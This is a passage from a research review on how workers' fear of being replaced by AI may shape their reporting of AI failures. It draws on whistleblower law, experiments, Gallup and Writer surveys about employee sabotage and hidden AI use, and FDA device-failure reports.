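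The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of this gap. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill refers to the use of AI as well as its development, so it could help people at companies that only use AI. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

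| Law or bill | Whom it protects | Would it cover the airline agent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers at any employer, including contractors and former staff | Yes, for suspected breaches of the AI Act, consumer law and some other EU rules |
| California's SB 53 | Certain safety staff at developers of the most powerful models | No |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in general | Yes, for suspected violations of the law |
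| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | Possibly, for violations of federal law or serious dangers |

All of these leave out the most common kind of report, which doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. For example, an agent might tell a supervisor that the assistant misread a date or drafted a rude reply. If the supervisor decides the agent is a complainer and holds it against them when the airline cuts jobs, whistleblower law is unlikely to help.

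## Experiments with workers who use or train AI

Most studies of job insecurity and silence compare people who already feel insecure with people who don't, so another difference between the groups could explain the result. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears worrying news or is monitored while working. Several recent experiments involve people who use AI or whose work trains it. They measure whether people share data, follow advice or accept blame, rather than whether they report failures.

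### Refusing to train a replacement

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) tested whether workers share less of what they know once they learn that employers can train AI on it. They recruited full-time US employees on Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and showed each of them one of two short animated videos. Both videos described AI systems that handle customer calls, file expense reports and make slides, but only one explained that such systems learn from recordings of people doing the work.

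The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports on the March 2026 version, which had 971 participants. The researchers offered them a $10 bonus for the survey data they had already supplied. Participants who had learned about AI training were more likely to refuse (41%, compared with 25% of the control group) and less willing to take future surveys at their existing pay.

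Since both videos described AI doing office work, the 16-point gap probably comes from the link to participants' own data, not from a general fear of AI. Survey-takers have some reason to worry about that link, because companies are building AI systems that imitate them. But some participants may have refused because they value their privacy or dislike being used.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the September 2025 draft, which had 1,039 participants, the great majority agreed to let the researchers use their responses to develop AI. Those who had learned about AI training were only about 3% less willing, a marginally significant difference. When the researchers asked about participants' main jobs, learning about AI training raised an index of unwillingness to share knowledge by 35%. The index included writing detailed documentation, which is probably the item most similar to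 reporting a failure. Unlike the refusals of $10, though, these answers were only stated intentions.

A report of an AI failure can also be training data. If the airline agent reports the wrong refund rule and attaches the right one, developers have an example of what the assistant should have said. Workers who withhold knowledge might therefore also withhold corrections, but the experiment did not test this. A correction can also spare the agent some angry callers, while participants got only the $10 for their survey data. But participants lost money by refusing the bonus, whereas an agent who doesn't report a failure usually loses nothing and attracts no attention.

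### How holding back protects pay

Cullen, Li and Li explain the behaviour with a model in which a firm bargains with its workers over pay in two periods. Suppose an agent's work is worth $100 a day to the airline, and the agent gets half of what the airline gains by employing them. Without AI, the agent earns $50 a day. Now suppose the airline records its agents in the first period and trains an assistant on the recordings. If the agents share everything they know, the assistant can do work worth $60 a day by itself in the second period. Employing the agent then adds only $40, so the agent's pay falls to $20.

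In general, pay in the second period is

γ(θ − α)

where θ is the value of the agent's work, α is the value of what the assistant can do alone, and γ is the agent's share of the gain. If α exceeds θ, pay is zero. An agent who can hold α down to $30 by keeping some tricks private will earn $35 instead of $20. If both periods count equally, holding back is worthwhile as long as it costs the agent less than $15 a day in effort.

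When all the agents hold back, the airline gets a worse assistant and worse service in the meantime. In the extreme case, where agents can hide everything at no loss to themselves, both they and the airline end up worse off than if AI had never existed. The airline might then do better by promising not to train AI on its agents' work.

The model predicts that people share more when they expect others to share, because an agent gains less from holding back once colleagues have taught the assistant most of what it needs. The same may be true of reporting failures, since keeping quiet about the refund rule protects nobody's job if the agent at the next desk is going to report it anyway.

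If each agent owns their recordings, they no longer have a reason to hold back, because better recordings are worth more to the airline. But if the agents all know much the same things, the airline can train an equally good assistant without any one of them. An agent who refuses to sell still faces a $60 assistant and still earns $20, so each agent who sells weakens the others' position. If the agents own the recordings collectively and bargain together, the airline has neither agents nor an assistant when talks fail. With collective bargaining, the agents' average pay returns to $50, or more if the assistant outperforms some of them. This analysis leaves out disputes within the group, such as whether experienced agents deserve a larger share.

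Workers in the survey still preferred individual ownership, but it would probably earn them little for reports of AI failures, because any agent who sees the wrong refund rule can report it.

A trial at a large consulting firm may show whether rewards can overcome this reluctance. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) is a registered plan to study about 5,000 employees in roughly 300 teams, whom the firm has invited to train AI agents on their own expertise. In half the teams, employees can earn recognition, career advancement and intellectual property they keep if they leave. The firm also tells some employees that it may combine similar agents, and others that their agents will compete.

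The main outcome is whether employees sign up, including whether their answer depends on how many similar colleagues do, which will test the prediction that people share more when others share. The trial runs until July 2027, and its registration gives no results. The researchers expect only 10% to 20% of employees to respond, and those who most fear being replaced may be among those who don't. Even a clear result would concern people who build an AI system from their own knowledge rather than people who report faults in a system their employer bought.

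### When workers gain from improving the AI

*Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) is more relevant to failure reports because its model counts rating an AI system's output as a way of training it. Wu and Sundararajan find that workers sometimes gain from improving the system.

Suppose a manager can't see how carefully an agent works and pays only when a customer's case ends well. The AI assistant alone succeeds in 50% of cases. A careful agent raises this to 90%, but being careful takes effort that the agent values at $10. To make care worthwhile, the manager has to pay $25 per success, because an extra 40% chance of earning $25 is worth $10. The careful agent then expects to earn $22.50 per case, or $12.50 after subtracting the value of the effort.

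Training raises the assistant's success rate to 70% alone and 95% with a careful agent. Care now adds only 25 percentage points, so the manager has to pay the agent $40 per success to induce it, and the agent gains $28 on average. But the manager may no longer want to pay for care. If a success is worth $100 more than a failure, care adds $25 on average and costs the manager $38, so the manager eliminates the agent's role. If a success is worth $500 more, care adds $125, and the agent keeps the job on better terms.

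This suggests that agents should be more willing to report failures in work where mistakes are expensive for the employer. However, Wu and Sundararajan have not tested their model on workers, and agents would need to know a lot about the airline's finances to act on it.

Some people train AI even though they expect it to replace them. In a survey of US data workers by the Communications Workers of America (CWA) union, 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to replace other people's. Data workers are paid to train AI, though, while an airline agent usually gets nothing extra for reporting a failure.

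### Looking too dependent on AI

A failure report also shows a supervisor how the worker uses AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, the economist David Almog tested how much workers care about what their AI use looks like to an evaluator. In July 2025 he hired 450 US freelancers to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as cat, clock and truck. After the worker chose a category for an image, an AI system that was right 85% of the time recommended one, and the worker could switch to it. Almog promised a second job at double the pay to 30% of the workers, chosen partly on scores from a human-resources specialist. In one group, the specialist would see only how accurate each worker was. In the other two, the specialist would also see how often the worker switched to the AI's answer.

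Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images when the specialist could not see them do so and on 26.2% when the specialist could. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when the specialist could see. They made about 4.3 fewer switches and gave 2.7 fewer correct answers per 100 images, so at least three-fifths of the additional advice they rejected was probably right.

They did this even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI system. He also told workers in one of the two visible groups that the specialist knew about their good track records, but this made no difference. The workers had some reason to be cautious. When some of them later scored other workers' results, they penalised three additional uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

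Other experiments found a similar penalty. In *The AI Penalty* (2026), Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues ran 13 studies with 4,956 participants, who consistently paid less to workers who had used AI. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could spend their own money to reduce other people's earnings. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of people who had relied entirely on a language model.

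The penalty in these studies is for using AI, not for criticising it, so catching the assistant's mistakes could improve an agent's image. Almog's workers seem to have cared about looking independent. When he offered to mention one strength of their choice in their public feedback, 25.8% of those who thought the feedback might also reveal heavy AI use chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of those whose AI use was private.

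If reporting works the same way, making reports visible could increase false reports as well as true ones, since workers rejected a lot of correct advice in order to look independent. A channel that names the reporter might also bring in many near misses but few of the errors that reached customers, since reporting those errors reveals that the worker relied on the AI assistant.

Workers in Almog's experiment could only accept or reject advice, so they had no way to tell the employer that the AI system was failing. Almog also fixed the share of workers who would get a second job so that they would not worry about AI reducing the amount of work available. The experiment therefore shows how concern about image affects workers when fear of replacement is low.

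### Blame in a team with AI

When an agent reports a failure, the supervisor must decide how much of it was the agent's fault. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on such judgements, with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and the story did not say which member had caused the mistake. Participants then rated one person's responsibility from 0 to 100. In some versions that person was an employee in the story, and in others participants imagined being that person themselves.

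Participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility when the other team member was an AI system rather than a person. Observers gave the employee about 65 points in a team with AI and 51 to 55 in a team with another person. People who imagined themselves in the role gave themselves 48 to 59 points with AI and 41 to 48 with a colleague. The difference was similar for falsified financial records and for a filing error that only created extra work. Participants saw the AI system as less free to decide what to do, which accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that measured it.

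This could make reporting riskier for agents. If an agent tells a supervisor that a customer got the wrong refund rule, and nobody can tell whether the assistant was wrong or the agent misread it, the agent may get more blame than if a colleague had supplied the rule. Agents who blame themselves may also never think of reporting the assistant. Both problems should be smaller when the agent has a screenshot of the assistant's answer, because the experiments concerned mistakes whose source was unclear.

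In Nashville, by contrast, trainee emergency call-takers often blamed the AI system for their own mistakes. They were being graded, while Nyilasy and colleagues' participants had no grade or job to protect. BCG's experiment compared two descriptions of an AI system and found that the "AI employee" label shifted blame towards AI. The bank studies compared an AI system with a person, so the BCG result does not contradict them. The researchers did not preregister the bank studies (publish their plans in advance), but all four studies found the same effect.

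In one of the four, participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much the situation threatened their sense of self-worth. Each additional point of threat was associated with taking about 2 points less responsibility. If displacement fear has a similar effect, fearful agents might blame the assistant more readily. But the researchers measured this feeling without inducing it, so it may not have caused the difference. Doubting one's worth also differs from expecting to lose one's job.

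### Raising the threat of replacement

In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) manipulated the threat of displacement by randomly assigning about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom to watch a video about AI displacing workers, a video about AI raising productivity, or a neutral video about AI companies. The displacement video reduced managers' intentions to adopt or advocate AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the control group's average on these intentions. The productivity video had no significant effect on average.

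The displacement video also changed managers' views of AI. Merritt and colleagues attribute the fall in support about equally to managers seeing fewer benefits and more risks in the technology. This suggests that information about job losses can make people judge AI more harshly even when they have not seen it make more mistakes. But this harsher judgment is not necessarily a distortion, because a manager who cares about staff can reasonably count the loss of their jobs as a risk. The managers also judged AI in general rather than particular outputs, and the study recorded their intentions, not their later actions.

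Merritt and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Atkin and others of football factories in Pakistan, where workers resisted a cost-saving technology by misinforming the owners about it. Adoption stayed low even though the technology had clear net benefits. The technology was not AI, but the case shows that workers' false reports can delay the adoption of a technology that works.

Other researchers have tested whether people notice or correct AI errors, without introducing a threat to their jobs. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right mark if the score was labelled as coming from AI rather than a person. When the score was too lenient,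 the label made no significant difference. If airline agents behave similarly, they may be more likely to leave an AI assistant's mistake uncorrected when the assistant wrongly refuses a refund than when it wrongly promises one.

In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants who were warned that the AI could be wrong later said they had detected errors, compared with 81.6% of those who were not warned. Their answers are similar to reports of AI failures, but the researchers asked everyone directly, so nobody had to decide whether to speak up. The warning may have helped people notice errors, or only made them more willing to say they had.

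### An experiment that would measure reporting

No published experiment appears to have varied the threat to people's jobs and then counted the AI failures they reported. Existing experiments each provide part of what such a study would need.

| Experiment | Was the threat to jobs varied? | Did participants see AI errors? | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen and colleagues | Only whether people knew their data could train AI | No | Sharing data |
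| *Barriers to AI Adoption* | No | Yes | Following AI advice |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | No | Only in a story, with the cause unclear | Assigning responsibility |
| Merritt and colleagues | Yes | No | Intending to adopt AI |
| Goulas and colleagues | No | Yes | Correcting a score |

Almog's image task would be a good starting point, because the researchers know the right answer for every image. They could add a button for reporting a faulty recommendation. They would tell half of the workers that the AI system will take over some of the second job if it performs well, and the other half that the number of places is fixed. They would then have to run the second job as described.

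These experiments should also vary how the reports are used. Some workers would learn that developers will use the reports to improve the system before the second job, and others that the employer will use them to decide whether to adopt it. If workers fear improving their replacement, the threat of replacement should reduce true reports in the first group, and if they hope to delay being replaced, it should increase false reports in the second. Without this separation, the two effects could cancel out.

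The researchers could pay workers for privately stating which answer they believe is right, to distinguish those who notice a failure but stay silent from those who miss it. Someone who privately rejects the AI's wrong answer but doesn't report it has noticed the failure and chosen not to disclose it. Someone who privately accepts the AI's answer but reports it as faulty is knowingly making a false report.

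Such an experiment would need about 1,500 noticed failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the reporting rate from 60% to 55%. With 50 images per worker, an error rate of 15% and half of the errors noticed, that means about 400 workers per group. The actual number would be higher, because decisions by the same worker tend to be similar.

Losing a $20 job is also much less frightening than losing a salary. An employer can't ethically threaten a random half of its staff with dismissal, but it could guarantee a random half of its teams that nobody will lose their job to the assistant for a year. If those teams reported more of the failures they noticed, or made fewer false reports, than the other teams, the difference would show how much the fear of replacement was distorting the reports.

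## Surveys of workers who use AI

Surveys can reach workers whose salaries may really be at risk. But they record what those workers say about themselves, and hardly any include questions about reporting AI failures. They are more useful for finding out how common the fear of losing one's job to AI is.

### How many workers expect AI to replace them

Since 2023, Gallup has asked a panel of US employees how likely it is that new technology, automation, robots or AI will eliminate their job within five years. *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026) reports that 3% to 4% say this is very likely and 14% to 19% say it is somewhat or very likely, depending on when Gallup asked. The combined share seems to be growing. LatestLY's *AI adoption in American workplaces increases amid growing concerns over job displacement* reports 15% in 2025 and 18% in February 2026. The February survey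 had 23,717 respondents, and the share was 23% among those whose organisations had adopted AI, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

Some of these workers have reason to worry. In organisations with at least 10,000 employees that had adopted AI, 33% of employees told Gallup that the workforce was shrinking and 30% that it was growing. In equally large organisations without AI, 23% said it was shrinking and 36% that it was growing. AI may not have caused the difference, because a company under pressure to save money might both buy AI and cut staff.

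In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked US workers to estimate their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 20% overall, 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't.

The 20% is close to Gallup's figure but measures something different. Among AI users, 40% put their chance of losing their job below 5%, and 10% put it above 50%, so the average doesn't describe either group well. Surveys also ask about different periods. The 40% of white-collar workers in *What is Work For?* who were concerned about replacement were asked about the next ten years.

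Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in layoffs or job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI. Fear of job loss was more closely related to how much people used AI. Among people in the same broad occupation and demographic group, those who used AI for ten more hours a week rated their chance of losing their job 3.2 points higher. More fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics or equipment maintenance, and less fearful users for writing. The researchers suggest that people become afraid when they see AI do the core of their job.

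If that is right, the most fearful workers are often the ones best able to recognise the AI's mistakes. A programmer can see that the AI's code is broken, whereas someone who uses AI to draft the occasional memo may not notice an error in it. If even a few frightened experts stop reporting, an employer could therefore miss more of the AI's mistakes than the number of silent workers suggests.

### Burnout and the role of managers

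Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* uses repeated Gallup surveys of the same people to compare each worker's answers at different times. When workers thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear, their engagement was 0.20 standard deviations lower and their burnout 0.18 standard deviations higher than when they did not. They were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job. These differences are modest. A fall of 0.20 standard deviations would move a typical worker from the 50th to about the 42nd percentile for engagement.

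Gallup did not ask these workers about AI failures, but a burnt-out agent probably checks fewer of the assistant's answers and has less energy to report the wrong ones.

The panel suggests that good management may calm workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI, even though managers usually can't promise job security. Employees who strongly agreed that they felt respected, or that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, were six to seven percentage points less likely to expect to lose their job to AI. This is a large difference, since fewer than 20% of all employees expect it. Good management mattered most for frequent AI users. Among workers who gave the highest rating for respect, the link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points weaker. Where organisations cared about wellbeing, it was 11.1 points weaker according to Gallup's article and up to 9.0 points weaker according to the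 abstract of Makridis's working paper.

Makridis concludes that managers shape how workers see AI. But people whose jobs really are safe may also feel better cared for, and a company planning layoffs may start treating its staff worse. Comparing each worker's answers over time removes the effect of a gloomy personality, but not the effect of a layoff rumour, which might make the same person feel both threatened and disrespected.

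### Who feels safe reporting

The survey most relevant to failure reports is by Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. Writer and Workplace Intelligence, a research agency, surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 senior executives between December 2025 and January 2026. HRreview reported that 28% of the employees had seen AI tools at work produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output. It also reported that 30% of the employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour inside the company because they feared retaliation, while 90% of the executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

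The gap between employees and executives may be smaller than it looks. If 30% of employees feel unsafe, up to 70% may feel safe, and an executive who says employees are comfortable may mean most of them. The two groups also answered different questions. Raising a concern about AI can mean asking for better training, which is much less risky than reporting that the company's software discriminates against customers.

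It is also unclear how many of the people who saw dangerous output were afraid to report it. The 28% and the 30% are both shares of all employees, so the two groups could overlap completely or not at all. Nor do these figures show how many people stayed silent, because some frightened employees will have reported a failure anyway and some who felt safe will not have bothered. Employees can also fear retaliation without expecting AI to take their jobs.

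The sample leaves out many frontline workers, including those who work beside warehouse robots. To be included, employees had to use generative AI at work, in a company with at least 100 staff. Writer's *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026) shows that they were spread evenly over customer support, sales, marketing, finance, legal and human resources, and that half of them were managers. Managers may feel safer than the people they supervise, in which case the figure for call-centre agents would be above 30%.

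Writer also has a commercial interest in the results. It tells readers that companies are failing with AI because they lack good tools and governance, and it sells both. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* of the project includes Writer's praise for the two companies' joint "campaigns". This interest could have affected which questions the survey included and which results Writer publicised, though it doesn't make the answers false.

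Writer's accounts of the survey also conflict. The press release lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, the Benelux countries, France and Germany, while the report's download page lists Australia and leaves out Ireland and Benelux. The download page says that 97% of employees benefit from AI, but the press release says that 97% of executives called AI beneficial. HRreview took the whole sample to be British.

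### What counts as sabotage

In the same survey, 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Writer's examples of sabotage are putting company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. The figure is therefore weak evidence that many workers try to make AI look bad, which would lead to overreporting. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account to finish work sooner, for example, risks the company's data but is hardly trying to stop the company from using AI.

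It is also unclear which behaviors count as sabotage. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 35% of employees had put proprietary information into public tools. If they all counted as saboteurs, the total share of saboteurs would have to be at least 35%.

Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025) describes the previous survey, which covered 800 employees in the United States in December 2024. Of these employees, 31% counted as saboteurs. The most common acts were entering company information into an unapproved tool (27%) and using tools their employer did not permit (20%). About one in ten said they tampered with performance metrics to make AI seem worse, produced poor output on purpose, or refused AI tools, outputs or training. Writer's wording does not make clear whether that figure applies to each of these acts separately or to all of them combined.

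Refusing AI output can also help the employer. An airline agent who declines to read out an AI's incorrect refund rule has refused its output, and could have counted as a saboteur.

A further 16% of employees in 2025 had known of an AI security leak and not reported it. This is the closest either survey comes to counting unreported failures, although the person who used the tool may be at fault for a leak. Writer lists not reporting a leak among the ways workers were "retaliating", but someone who caused the leak by using a banned tool has an obvious reason other than revenge to keep quiet. Writer does not say how many employees knew of a leak and did report it, so the reporting rate is unknown.

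The 2025 survey asked saboteurs, "What are the main reasons you're working against your company's generative AI strategy?" This wording assumes that they were working against the strategy, which someone who had merely used an unapproved tool might dispute. They gave these answers:

| Reason | Share of saboteurs, 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI diminishes my value or creativity | 33% |
| I don't want AI to take over my job | 28% |
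| AI has too many security issues | 28% |
| My company's AI tools are low-quality | 28% |
| AI is adding to my workload | 24% |
| My company's AI strategy is poorly executed | 22% |
| AI is inherently biased and unethical | 20% |
| I don't like change | 17% |

Angelo (2026) reports in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* that 30% of saboteurs in 2026 named fear for their job as a reason. Security risks followed with 28%, and diminished value and a poorly executed strategy with 26% each. The shares for all reasons add up to 200%, so the average saboteur gave two. 70% of saboteurs did not mention fear for their job, although the article's headline makes it sound like the main cause.

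About 9% of employees were saboteurs who cited fear for their job, both in 2026 (0.29 × 0.30) and in 2025 (0.31 × 0.28). The share would be larger if it included everyone who felt that AI diminished their value, since displacement fear covers the devaluing of a job as well as its loss. But most of the acts did not involve making AI look worse. If the employees who tampered with metrics in 2025 had the same reasons as other saboteurs, at most about 3% of all employees tampered with metrics out of fear for their job.

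The 2025 and 2026 surveys are hard to compare because the later one added seven countries. The fall from 31% to 29% could also be chance, given the sample sizes. EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* compares 44% of Gen Z employees in 2026 with 41% in 2025. However, Writer's 2025 report attributes the 41% to Gen Z in one place and to Millennials and Gen Z together in others.

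A few agents who complain about correct answers could hide a fall in true reports. In the call centre where 100 agents handle 10,000 answers a month, they send in about 60 true reports and 10 false ones. If 30 agents feel unsafe and report nothing, three complain about 5% of the correct answers they see, and the other 67 behave as before, the manager receives 42 true reports and about 21 false ones. The total falls by only a tenth, from 70 to 63, although true reports fall by 30%. These assumptions are extreme, since many people who feel unsafe still speak up, but the example shows how both of Writer's findings could be true in the same workplace without a manager noticing much change.

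Employees may also underestimate the risk of seeming hostile to AI. Only 27% thought that refusing to use it could get them fired, according to EMARKETER, while 60% of executives said they planned to lay off people who couldn't or wouldn't use it. If those plans become widely known, more workers may worry that reporting an AI failure will make them look unwilling to use AI.

### Hiding knowledge and harming the employer

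Academic researchers have asked more directly whether workers who fear AI are more likely to withhold information. They call the fear "AI awareness", meaning the perception that AI may replace one's job or harm one's career, which is close to displacement fear. The name is confusing, because someone can know a lot about AI without feeling threatened by it.

*When robot knocks, knowledge locks* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 311 employees in various industries in China, first about AI awareness (how threatened they felt by AI) and two weeks later about knowledge hiding. Employees who felt more threatened said they hid more knowledge. The correlation was 0.40, so differences in AI awareness could account for about 16% of the differences in knowledge hiding. The link remained after controlling for factors such as age, income and length of service (β = 0.359).

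Liu and colleagues define knowledge hiding as withholding knowledge that somebody has asked for. It includes pretending not to know, giving false information, and refusing on the grounds that the information is confidential. At the airline, an agent would be hiding knowledge if a developer asked whether the assistant had been making mistakes and the agent, who knew about the refund rule, said no. Most failure reports are unprompted, and staying silent takes less effort when nobody asks. If fearful workers hide what they know even when asked, employers won't solve the problem just by asking more often.

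There are reasons to be cautious about this study. The average answer about knowledge hiding was 3.60 on a five-point scale, so the typical respondent leaned towards agreeing with statements such as "I agree to help others but provide incorrect information". That is a surprising amount of dishonesty to admit to, and some people may have misread the statements or answered carelessly. The paper also gives the reliability of the knowledge-hiding scale as 0.84 in one place and 0.93 in another.

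For *Assist me or replace me?* (2024), Bai, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 327 employees in China who worked with AI in sales, manufacturing, logistics and other industries. Employees who felt more threatened by AI reported more counterproductive work behaviour (β = 0.448), meaning acts such as sabotage that harm, or are meant to harm, an employer's legitimate interests. Emotional exhaustion and a weaker sense of mutual obligation with the employer together accounted for about 31% of the link, with exhaustion accounting for the larger share. Some of these employees may therefore have been acting out of exhaustion rather than trying to protect their jobs.

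Neither study measured reports of AI failures. Knowledge hiding resembles underreporting, but counterproductive behaviour could either increase or reduce reporting, since an agent who wants to harm the airline might invent complaints or might not report the wrong refund rule, so that it keeps misleading customers. The best reason to think that the link with withholding is causal comes from a separate experiment by Cullen, Li and Li, in which people who learned that AI could train on their data shared less of it.

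### Hidden AI use

People who hide that they use an AI tool can't easily report its errors. If a marketing employee secretly uses a chatbot to write a product description and the chatbot invents a feature, reporting the mistake means revealing where the description came from. An employee who catches the error will probably delete it without telling anyone. If a customer finds it first, the employer, unaware of the chatbot, will blame the employee for being careless.

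*Why Hide AI Use?* reports on a two-wave survey of 635 marketing employees who used AI at work. The best predictors of concealment were fear of being judged badly, anxiety about AI, a feeling that AI threatened their creativity, and trust in management. Job insecurity was not among these four, but it was part of some combinations of conditions that went with concealment. An employee who feels replaceable might hide AI use because it would show that a machine can do part of the job. The researchers say their results do not establish cause and effect.

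The fear of being judged has some basis. In Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, evaluators who learned that someone had used AI rated that person lazier, less principled and less worthy of recommendation. Atlassian sells workplace software and may have a commercial interest in the result, but Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues found a similar penalty in their experiments on pay.

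Concealment matters less when the employer has installed the assistant for everyone. The airline knows that its agents use the assistant, so they can hide only how much they rely on it. But if an agent stops trusting the assistant and starts putting customers' questions into a personal chatbot account, the airline won't hear about the chatbot's failures, or about the assistant's, which the agent now avoids. In Writer's 2026 survey, 16% of employees said they used AI tools that their employer had explicitly banned. Their employers probably have no procedure for reporting errors made by banned tools.

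### Why these surveys can't show that fear changes reporting

If a survey did ask about failure reports and found that fearful agents filed fewer of them, the reason might be that their AI failed less often, not that fear had silenced them. Suppose two call centres each handle 10,000 AI answers a month. The assistant gets 3% of its answers wrong at the first centre and 1% at the second. At both, agents notice half of the failures and report 60% of those they notice, so the first centre's agents file 90 true reports and the second's file 30. Agents at the second centre also have more reason to fear replacement, because their assistant is better. A researcher who surveyed both centres would find that the more fearful agents filed a third as many reports, even though they were just as likely to report a failure they noticed.

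Surveys can also make fear appear to increase reporting when it doesn't. People who use AI for more hours a week see more failures and are also more afraid of losing their jobs, so they could file more reports than other people even if fear had no effect on reporting or slightly reduced it. Reporting could also lead to fear, for example if an agent reports the refund rule, hears nothing, and concludes that the airline has stopped caring about its staff.

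Liu and colleagues asked about fear two weeks before they asked about behaviour, which reduces common-method bias but doesn't remove it. Employees who readily admit to unflattering things will report more fear in the first survey and more silence in the second.

People also tend to give answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. It pushes different answers in different directions:

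| What people say | Likely error | Why |
|---|---|---|
| I have sabotaged AI, hidden knowledge or concealed my AI use | Too low | These acts are embarrassing and could get someone dismissed |
| I did it because I feared for my job | Too low | A worry about security sounds more responsible |
| I don't feel safe reporting | Too high, if employees trust the survey | Fear is a better excuse for silence than indifference |
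| I have seen dangerous AI output | Unclear | Noticing it looks vigilant, but not having reported it looks bad |
| My employees are comfortable raising concerns (executives) | Too high | A frightened workforce reflects badly on its leaders |

Employees who suspect that their employer will see their answers may hide that they feel unsafe. Surveys may also understate or overstate fear of replacement, since some workers don't like to admit that a machine could do their job, while others may exaggerate the danger in protest. Researchers can use question formats that protect respondents, but the size of these errors in surveys on AI is unknown.

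The figure of 9% for employees who said they were saboteurs and feared for their jobs probably understates how many acted on that fear. It probably overstates how many tried to make AI look worse, because most of what Writer counts as sabotage has another purpose.

### Bad tools and empty strategies

Some employees who complain about AI are right. In 2025, as many saboteurs cited low-quality tools as cited fear for their jobs. Executives' answers in 2026 support the complaints about strategy. Three-quarters said their company's AI strategy was "more for show" than for real guidance, and 48% called AI adoption a massive disappointment, up from 34% a year earlier. An employee who refuses to use a useless tool, or who reports its failures every day, may not fear being replaced by it.

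Confusion could also explain some of the burnout that accompanies AI use. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used Gallup's panel to compare workplaces with and without a clear AI strategy. Frequent AI users had burnout scores 0.115 standard deviations higher than non-users in workplaces without a clear strategy, but only about 0.04 higher in workplaces with one. Among people who had changed employers, the corresponding differences were 0.27 and about 0.04. Companies with clear strategies also tended to have more trusted leaders and better feedback, so the strategy itself may be only part of the reason the difference was smaller there.

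Employees may also keep quiet because they expect reporting to change nothing. In Writer's 2026 survey, 36% of executives said their company had no formal plan for supervising AI agents. At a company like that, an employee who sees an agent make a dangerous mistake may not know whom to tell, or whether that person could do anything.

These explanations predict different things. If agents complain because the assistant is bad, they should complain less once the airline improves it. If they complain because they fear replacement, a better assistant could make them complain more. Agents who stay silent because they think reporting is futile should speak up more after the airline visibly fixes something that an agent reported, but those who fear improving a replacement may not.

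## Records of AI failures from workplaces

Surveys depend on workers to admit which AI failures they saw but didn't report. Regulators, hospitals and volunteers also keep records of reported AI failures. These failures happened in real use, but the records often leave out who noticed them.

### Reports to medical-device regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a database of reported problems with medical devices, including devices that use AI. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries. They must also report malfunctions that harmed nobody but would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again, so the database should include some near misses. Doctors, nurses and patients may report problems but don't have to.

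Few frontline staff report AI failures directly. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, of which 16% described harm. Manufacturers filed 241, hospitals or other facilities filed 11, and the other 14 were voluntary reports that could have come from patients as well as staff. At most 25 reports, or 9%, came straight from staff or their employers. Staff probably prompted many of the others, since manufacturers often hear about faults from the people who use their devices, but the manufacturer then writes the account of what went wrong.

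In one of the voluntary reports, an anonymous reporter complained that a hospital's insulin-dosing software lowered blood sugar too aggressively, and linked it to several bad outcomes, including a death. The reporter identified no specific event, and the manufacturer could not confirm any. Nobody could ask this person for details, whereas NASA's analysts can phone a pilot before they remove the pilot's name from a report.

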